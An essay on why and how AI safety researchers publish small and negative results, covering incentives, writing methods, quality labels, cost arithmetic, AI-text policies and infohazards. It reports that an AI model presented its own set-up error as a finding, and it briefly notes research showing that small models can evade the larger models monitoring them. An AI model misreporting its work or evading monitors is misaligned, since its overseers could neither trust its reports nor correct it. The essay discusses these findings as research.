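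Publishing partial results could make ambitious work less risky. A researcher whose two-year plan fails can still show which approaches she ruled out and how well she tested them, and an employer can give her credit for that instead of seeing a two-year gap in her CV. Publishing only reduces the risk if assessors read the write-up and judge its quality. If they count publications, she will do better by splitting easy projects into small papers, and advice to publish more will make Braun's problem worse. The reviewer who reads one or two projects out of seven gives applicants little reason to split their work this way, but a programme that judges itself by how many papers its alumni publish may encourage it.

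Partial results from ambitious projects are also harder to assess. One commenter on Braun's post thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many of the proposals, and that most of them had strong opinions about which directions were worthwhile. A researcher can help by reporting a specific intermediate claim that a less specialised reader can check, such as "this method fails on networks of more than two layers". She should not present it as progress towards the larger goal unless she can show the connection. Careless claims of that kind were part of Shlegeris's complaint about ambitious interpretability.

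## Quality, time and the reasons to hold back

If more people publish small results, some of what they publish will be bad. Weak write-ups mislead readers, use up reviewers' time and can damage an author's reputation.

Small positive results are especially likely to mislead. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda cites a study of 103 attempts to repeat psychology findings. The study grouped the findings by p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Those at 0.005 or below held up in 74% of attempts, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. Nanda advises anyone doing exploratory work to doubt results with a p-value above 0.001, because they could have tested many hypotheses. Much of a two-week sprint is exploration, so a marginal positive result from one deserves little trust.

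Nanda usually ignores a paper he doesn't understand, or assumes it is wrong unless he has strong evidence otherwise. He thinks much better of work that admits its limitations. An author therefore risks more damage to their reputation by being unclear or claiming too much than by reporting a modest result.

### A registry for experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a new venue that would deliberately accept negative and neutral results. Researchers would submit their plans before running an experiment, ideally in return for a guarantee that the venue would publish whatever they found.

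Researchers could then see what others had tried and avoid repeating it. Scher also thought that automated researchers might one day read thousands of small studies and use them to forecast how AI systems will behave.

Scher saw many problems, though. Much of the work might be too poor to use, since a failure means little unless the researcher was competent. Somebody would have to check that, and the people best able to do it might have better uses for their time. The registry would need support from most of the relevant researchers and would still miss private work. Authors might not bother to write for a venue their peers didn't respect. He was also unsure whether a registry would make research more varied, since it might keep people from all trying the same bad idea first but might also lead them to copy each other's projects.

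He concluded that the registry didn't seem a very good idea, given its costs and chances of success. He preferred two cheaper options. Respected researchers could publicly encourage negative results, which Nanda now does, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. The grants seem to address the right problem if AI safety resembles the social science that Franco and colleagues studied, where most null results were never written up.

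Most of Scher's objections are about reviewed venues and apply less to blog posts, though readers of an unreviewed post have to check it themselves.

### Quality bars and labels

Some organisations publish less to keep quality high. In *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*, Boris the Brave mentions a MATS project with Redwood Research, but says it is too early to write about because Redwood wants a high bar for publication. A high bar protects readers from careless results and keeps those results from reflecting badly on Redwood's other work. It also delays useful findings and may prevent some from being published at all. Boris could still post several side projects in the meantime. Newcomers who join an organisation's project should ask at the start what they will be allowed to publish, and when.

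Other organisations hold their main papers to a high standard and publish rougher work separately. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, publishes what it calls "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation" in its *Notes* (2026). Each note carries a warning that it has had less review than METR's main research and may not represent the organisation's views. Some are very small, such as one describing what a researcher saw in two runs of a model trying to recreate computer games.

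Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024) includes minor points that the company's interpretability team didn't expect to turn into papers. The team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In one item, researchers tried to reproduce the team's early tables of word patterns learned by a tiny language model. The result was surprisingly sensitive to details of the training. In the best runs, about 25% to 75% of the patterns made sense, and the researchers advise suspicion of any table where fewer than about 10% do. This would hardly fill a paper, but it could save someone weeks of trying to work out why their own tables make no sense.

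The same issue includes a partial result. The team wanted to measure how reliably four SAE features respond to the concepts they seem to represent, so they had a language model search 160,000 pieces of text for those concepts. The team reported that the Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give enough data, and gave results for the other three features.

These labels work partly because readers already trust METR and Anthropic to run an experiment properly. Readers don't have that reason to trust an unknown author, so she also has to show her code and her checks. A label can also get lost when somebody cites the post, so it is safer to put the caution in the claim itself. The newcomer who looked for a representation of uncertainty could write that, on one model and one set of prompts, her method predicted the model's uncertainty only slightly better than reading its output did. She shouldn't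 write that language models lack such a representation.

### How much time a write-up deserves

In Nanda's method, the author starts with one to three specific claims. She writes down each claim and its evidence, then checks the evidence, ideally by rebuilding the critical experiments in a different way. Next, she condenses the project into a short list of bullet points and notes how readers might misunderstand it. She then expands the list into a full outline, makes the figures and writes the text, checking after each step whether the argument still holds. Nanda likes to give feedback early because he can comment on an outline much faster than on eight pages of dense prose.

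He suggests, only half joking, that authors spend about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined. Most readers never get past the first one or two of these.

A small project can stop early in this sequence. If the newcomer can't state even one claim, she probably has nothing to publish yet. If she has one claim, a short summary with a plot, the main limitation and a link to the code may be enough for a post. She needs the full text only if the result is complicated or she wants to submit it somewhere that expects a paper.

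Daniel Tan, an AI safety researcher, describes almost the opposite order in *Notes* (Tan, 2026). He first puts every experiment he feels good about into a draft, roughly in the order he did them, and then works out what he can claim. This may suit someone who doesn't yet know what their project showed. The draft isn't ready to publish until they have worked out the claim, because readers would otherwise have to find it themselves.

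#### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a post takes 8 hours to write, and repeating the project would take someone else 40 hours. If each person who would otherwise repeat it has a 25% chance of finding the post first and skipping the project, the post saves 10 hours per person on average. It would therefore be expected to save more time than it took to write if there were more than 0.8 such people.

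Readers' time counts too. If 200 people spend 3 minutes each on the post, that adds 10 hours and brings the total to 18, so the post needs 1.8 repeaters to break even.

A paper might take 60 hours and double the chance of stopping each repeater to 50%. It would save 20 hours per repeater on average, so it would need 3 repeaters to break even, before counting readers' time. But the author could have written the post instead, and the paper's extra 52 hours of work would save only 10 more hours per repeater. The paper is therefore the better choice only if more than 5.2 people would otherwise repeat the project, and few two-week sprints are likely to attract that many.

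The 40-hour figure may also be too high. Tan used to abandon projects when he heard that someone else planned to do them, and now thinks this was a mistake. The other person may never finish, or may do a different version, and people often learn a lot by doing the work themselves. If half of a repeater's time would be well spent anyway, the post needs 3.6 repeaters instead of 1.8.

This calculation leaves out what the author learns by writing, any benefit to her career, and the value to readers who weren't going to repeat the project but change their plans because of the post. A post that falls slightly short of breaking even may still be worth writing, but weeks of polishing are hard to justify.

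### What AI changes

AI has made experiments and drafts quicker to produce. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

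A post that is quick to write, about an experiment that is quick to repeat, can easily waste more time than it saves. Suppose AI cuts the work in the earlier example to a quarter, so that the post takes 2 hours to write and the project takes 10 hours to repeat. Each would-be repeater now saves 2.5 hours on average. If we counted only the author's time, the post would still break even at 0.8 repeaters. But 200 readers still spend a total of 10 hours on it, so the break-even point rises from 1.8 repeaters to 4.8.

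The author can reduce this reading time by putting the result in the title and first two sentences. If 190 of the readers leave after 30 seconds and the other 10 stay for 10 minutes, they spend about 3.3 hours in total, and the post needs only about 2.1 repeaters. Automated readers like those Scher imagined would reduce the reading time further, since they could search old failures without taking anyone's attention.

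AI is less help in deciding what a result means. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met that standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that matters a great deal for negative results. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who let it write up the experiment and didn't check the runs would have published a set-up error as a result about the models.

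#### The rules on AI-written text

Nanda rejects applications that read like machine-written filler, but he uses language models for his own posts. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model tidy it in his style and then edits the result.

He described this in the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which set stricter rules for the forum in 2026. Authors must now put text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a labelled block, even if they edited it afterwards. They don't need the label for light editing, for code, or for facts and arguments they found with a model's help but wrote in their own words. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its detector, including those by established users.

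The policy exists because readers want to know what the author believes. If they ask why she is so confident about some point, she shouldn't have to answer that she didn't write the sentence and doesn't agree with it. This matters for a failed project because much of its value is in the author's judgment of why it failed.

Nanda worried that the rules would cover several of his own popular posts, including his guide for newcomers, and that readers would take the label as a sign of low quality. Moderators replied that dictation with light tidying is fine and that his posts would have passed. Another author in the discussion had been writing a long series by a similar method, but reread the tidied transcripts, found them "basically useless" and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. The transcripts had made sense only to someone who already understood the subject.

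LessWrong moderators review a new user's first post before it appears, and they are unlikely to approve one that consists mostly of text labelled as machine-generated. A personal site is the only venue where the author alone sets the quality standard.

ArXiv punishes carelessness more heavily. Authors risk a one-year suspension if their paper contains what arXiv's scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output (CERN Courier, 2026). References to papers that don't exist would count, as would leftover AI-generated instructions to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). An honest author can avoid the penalty by opening every reference and reading the whole paper before submitting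 it.

### Harm and secrecy

Some results, including negative ones, are dangerous to publish. If a researcher finds that a safety filter fails on a certain kind of prompt, she has a negative result about the filter and a way to get past it. Defenders may still need to know about the weakness. METR published a note in October 2025 reporting that small models can learn to evade larger ones that monitor them. A researcher with such a result has to judge whether publishing it would help people fix the weakness more than it would help others exploit it, and whether she can warn the developer first.

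Some people in AI safety would keep nearly all AI research private. They point out that far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, and that the capabilities group has far more money. Almost any insight into how models work could help both groups. On this view, a researcher should ask whether her result helps safety more than it helps capabilities, and publishing is wrong even if the net harm is small. An idea that is already public may still be worth holding back, because a new post can draw more attention to it.

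Critics reply that it is hard to advance capabilities by accident. Most papers make no difference to the leading systems, and busy researchers ignore ideas that come without strong evidence. Secrecy also slows safety research, since people think worse when they can't discuss their work.

One critic argued that staying silent to avoid advancing capabilities would be a bad trade if it halved the speed of safety research. The critic imagined ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, the total effort on capabilities would rise by only 10%, and publishing safety work should help capabilities much less than that.

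The weak point in this argument is that some safety work speeds up AI development more than its share of researchers would suggest. The usual example is training models on human ratings of their answers, which began partly as safety research and helped turn text predictors into useful products. People still dispute how much it sped up development.

The critics of secrecy seem right about most small negative results. A capabilities team gains little from learning that one method of detecting uncertainty barely beats reading the output. Holding back could be right if a researcher happened to find a cheap way to train models faster and confirmed that it worked. Even one of these critics advised reconsidering publication in that case.

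#### Trade secrets

Companies also hold results back to protect their business. Tan suspects that AI labs have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science they can never publish because it is too close to the secrets of how they train their models. He suggests this might explain why Anthropic said so little in a post about how it shapes its model's motivations. Tan's guess is plausible, and if he is right, outsiders may be repeating failures that the labs already know about, and encouraging the labs to publish won't fix that. A lab employee usually can't decide alone whether to publish, whereas an independent researcher working on a public model has no such secrets to protect.

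#### Embarrassment

A newcomer may hold back a null result for months, even though it is neither dangerous nor secret, because she is embarrassed by it or feels that she must first test five more models. Tan calls this kind of requirement a "fake prerequisite". He once left an email about his career plans unanswered for about two weeks because he felt he had to work out his whole future first, then found it easy to reply with what he already knew. Similarly, the newcomer can report her result for the one model she tested and say that she tested only one.

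A researcher who is unsure why she is holding back a result can imagine that a stranger published the same result tomorrow. If that would worry her, she may have found something dangerous, but if she would be relieved, the problem is probably perfectionism.

#### Sharing privately

A researcher who is unsure whether a write-up could help someone cause harm can first send it to one or two experienced people she trusts. If they see no problem, she can show it to a wider group and then publish it. Scher thought that researchers who registered an experiment in advance shouldn't have to publish a dangerous result, though he noted that withholding it might itself reveal something.

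Private sharing disadvantages people outside the group. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* is by someone from a country with very few AI safety researchers, who was shocked by how often "insider" knowledge helped during the programme. None of it was secret, but most of it probably wasn't online. If a harmless failure is shared only among friends, a newcomer abroad won't hear about it and may repeat it.

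A researcher can also publish the conclusion and withhold the dangerous details. She might report how often a filter failed but leave out the prompts that got past it. Readers then couldn't fully check her result, so she should ask at least one independent researcher to run the prompts, and name that person in the post.
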